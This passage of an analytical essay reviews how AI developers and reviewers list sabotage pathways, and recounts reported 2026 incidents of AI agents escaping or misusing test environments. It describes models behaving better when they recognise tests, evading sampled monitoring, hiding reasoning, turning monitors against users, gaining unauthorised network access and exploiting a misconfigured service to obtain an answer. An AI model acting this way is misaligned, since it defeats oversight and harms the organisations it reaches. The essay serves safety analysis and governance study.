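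8. It sabotages research at another large AI developer.
9. It sabotages decisions in a major government.

For each pathway, Anthropic named the factors that reduce the risk and estimated how strong each one is. It also claimed that the model, Claude Opus 4, was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Anthropic (2025) found these general claims reassuring but not "sufficient on their own", so it also examined the pathways separately. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

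Each general claim is evidence against every pathway, which saves work but also creates a shared weakness. If Opus 4 could hide its reasoning after all, several pathways would become more dangerous at once, much as one wrong weight misled both the hospital's checker and its pharmacist.

By 2026 Anthropic had dropped the pathway about leaks and was using a list of eight. In effect, its August report divides the expected harm from misaligned models into three parts:

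total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose.

Arguing from a list of possible failures that a system is safe requires the premise that the list is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states this premise as a numbered claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", and supports it mainly by saying that Anthropic searched carefully and these were the pathways it could think of. The claim gets about two pages, compared with about nine for the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Stating the premise openly is an improvement on most safety cases, because reviewers can challenge it directly. But a developer's own careful search is weak evidence that its list is complete.

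### What METR found missing

In its 2025 review, METR agreed that low risk on the nine pathways would mean low sabotage risk overall. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) reached the same judgement about the eight pathways for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In both reviews METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, and most of its objections were to the evidence.

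One objection was to how Anthropic decided what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The reported result was none out of 16, but five had originally said that this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Questioning only the people who gave those answers also biases the result, because it can only lower the count.

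METR's other main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them than in real use. The reasoning about three of the eight pathways relied on those tests, so METR marked it down. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of about 10%. If a perfect monitor checked a random 10% of sessions, a model that misbehaved in seven sessions would still have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of escaping notice.

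METR added causes to the pathways already on the list. In 2025 it pointed out that a model could slow down safety research by steering a team towards the wrong questions, even if it did every experiment well. In 2026 it noted that misalignment could arise early in training, although Anthropic's argument had focused on the later stage of reinforcement learning. It also described a failure that could defeat two safeguards at once. A message that turned other copies of Claude against their users might also work on the AI systems that monitor those copies.

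METR's questions also led Anthropic to find a possible problem that a reviewer with only the finished document would have had no reason to suspect. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to do this was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

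The clearest case of a missing route is in a different part of Anthropic's work, on the danger that AI will automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did not find the February report's conclusion adequately supported, partly because the report overlooked the danger of AI speeding up research without fully automating it. This omission is serious because a company would reach partial automation before full automation.

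Outside reviewers can add pathways, but in the sabotage reviews they mostly tested the ones they were given. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers draw up their own pathways and compare them with the developer's. METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since assessed the danger of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though Anthropic had already listed unauthorised deployment.

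### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for particular risks. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a company crosses the July 2026 version's research threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

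In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public report would not have known that a 2% measurement error could change whether the figure reached two.

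METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The problem was that the public report had presented a borderline judgment as clear, not that anyone had left out a danger. Boeing's hazard assessment had a similar problem when it rated a known hazard too low.

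The public can't check most of this for itself. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Reviewers' access also varies. For *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, but reviewers who see only a company's report can examine its argument more easily than the facts behind it.

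Those facts can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company downgraded its February verdict after a gap in its safeguards came to light late. The Nimrod's safety case contained the same kind of mistake about fire suppression. Checking that each safeguard was switched on would have corrected both documents, but a longer list of hazards would not have. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so by August.

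### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI require

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centers on "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. The company chooses them by considering the main foreseeable paths to such harm. Under the September 2025 version, before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company must show in a safety case review that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The framework refers to systematic risk identification but doesn't prescribe a method such as STPA.

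DeepMind therefore does much of its searching for dangers when it chooses the levels, and a danger it overlooks then may never lead to a safety case. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that these categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a misaligned model. The categories also leave out ordinary mistakes and the effects of many AI systems interacting, although DeepMind's researchers have written about both.

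The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework asks for two documents. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has become dangerously capable in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it has, a Safeguards Report combines a small enumeration of failures with a safety argument. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each with the safeguards against it, and assesses the remaining risk.

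OpenAI's framework limits the search for risks in advance. A risk can become a tracked category only if it is plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either impossible to undo or too sudden to stop. Requiring risks to be measurable is practical, because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't test, but this leaves some of the least understood dangers outside the main process. OpenAI puts several of these, including models that undermine safeguards, in a separate group of risks for further research.

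No established standard exists for judging which of these approaches is adequate, and Carlucci and colleagues note that general-purpose AI has no risk-management standard against which to compare a company's practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that the practices AI companies are developing are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it. In established risk management, an organisation identifies the sources of risk and the events they could lead to before it analyses how likely and severe those events are. A company that begins with a fixed set of capability tests has already partly decided which risks to look for. Ziosi and colleagues add that an area in which they list few problems may simply be poorly understood, and the same applies to a short list of hazards.

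### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring both a safety argument and a list of possible failures. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those with the most capable models agree to follow a "structured process" for identifying systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. They list possible risks, taking into account what is known about the model and about incidents with similar models. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

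Under the Code, the developer writes scenarios for each risk and models the pathways by which the harm could happen. It also submits a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, how much safety margin it has allowed, and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold. This report is effectively a safety case, though the Code doesn't call it one. The Code calls for up-to-date modelling methods but doesn't specify any, so a developer could comply with a thorough STPA or with something closer to a premortem.

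California's SB 53 is less specific about the search. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they manage the risk from using models internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

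SB 53 thus names some harms as a starting point but doesn't require a developer to look for every route to them, or to argue in a particular form that it has blocked those routes. It has no list of pitfalls like the one in UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles. Carlucci and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines loss of control fully enough for regulators to oversee it consistently. Two companies could both comply while looking for different things.

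New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers. Unlike the other two states' laws, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How many hidden failures these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only compares a company's records with its framework would confirm that the company searched as promised, but would be unlikely to notice a route to failure that was missing from the framework. The rail auditors who followed paper trails before the Ladbroke Grove crash had the same limitation.

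### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of accidents that can be used to check these lists. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models had then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

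Anthropic searched its own records in response. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

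OpenAI's models broke through the barrier between the test and the outside world. In Anthropic's tests, the barrier was missing because an outside partner had misconfigured the environment, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. A better barrier would have helped in the first two cases but not in the last.

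None of the pathways in Anthropic's 2025 and early 2026 sabotage reports closely matches these events. The nearest is a model copying itself out of the company and operating independently. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving Claude partly to models willing to do harm to finish a narrow task, and partly to poor operational security. The pathways are mostly about a model that works against its developers, whereas these models were pursuing the task they had been given.

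Anthropic can reasonably argue that its lists cover routes to catastrophe and that no catastrophe occurred. It also says that earlier system cards, the technical reports published with each model, had described both behaviours involved: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. METR had also noted in March that Opus 4.6 tended to acquire access keys, but none of the listed pathways connected that tendency with a test environment open to the internet. Leveson would still count an agent with hacking skills, no safeguards and an unintended internet connection as a hazard.

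OpenAI had an even closer warning in its own 2024 system card for a model called o1, which described a hacking test whose target had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured service on the machine that hosted the test and used it to get the answer. The incident was harmless and stayed within OpenAI's own systems, but an engineer who applied the guide word "more" to it in a HAZOP might have asked what a more capable model could reach.

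The incidents also weaken one reason for confidence in Opus 4.6. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of the model had entered a real organisation's systems during a test in January. Anthropic missed this in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August while gathering records for METR. METR's statement about public use was accurate, but a lack of known incidents is weak evidence if nobody has searched the records. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.

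Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, because a search that often missed incidents would probably have missed at least one of the four. Still, both stages could overlook the same kind of case. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for important reviews, since one model may miss the same problem every time.

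Some outsiders had come closer to describing these events before the companies disclosed them. In April the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had warned of an "unsafe operating envelope created by human error". Anthropic's misconfigured tests fit that description well, but so would many other accidents. To prevent these events, somebody would have had to ask which environments relied on an outside partner's settings, and then check whether they were really offline.
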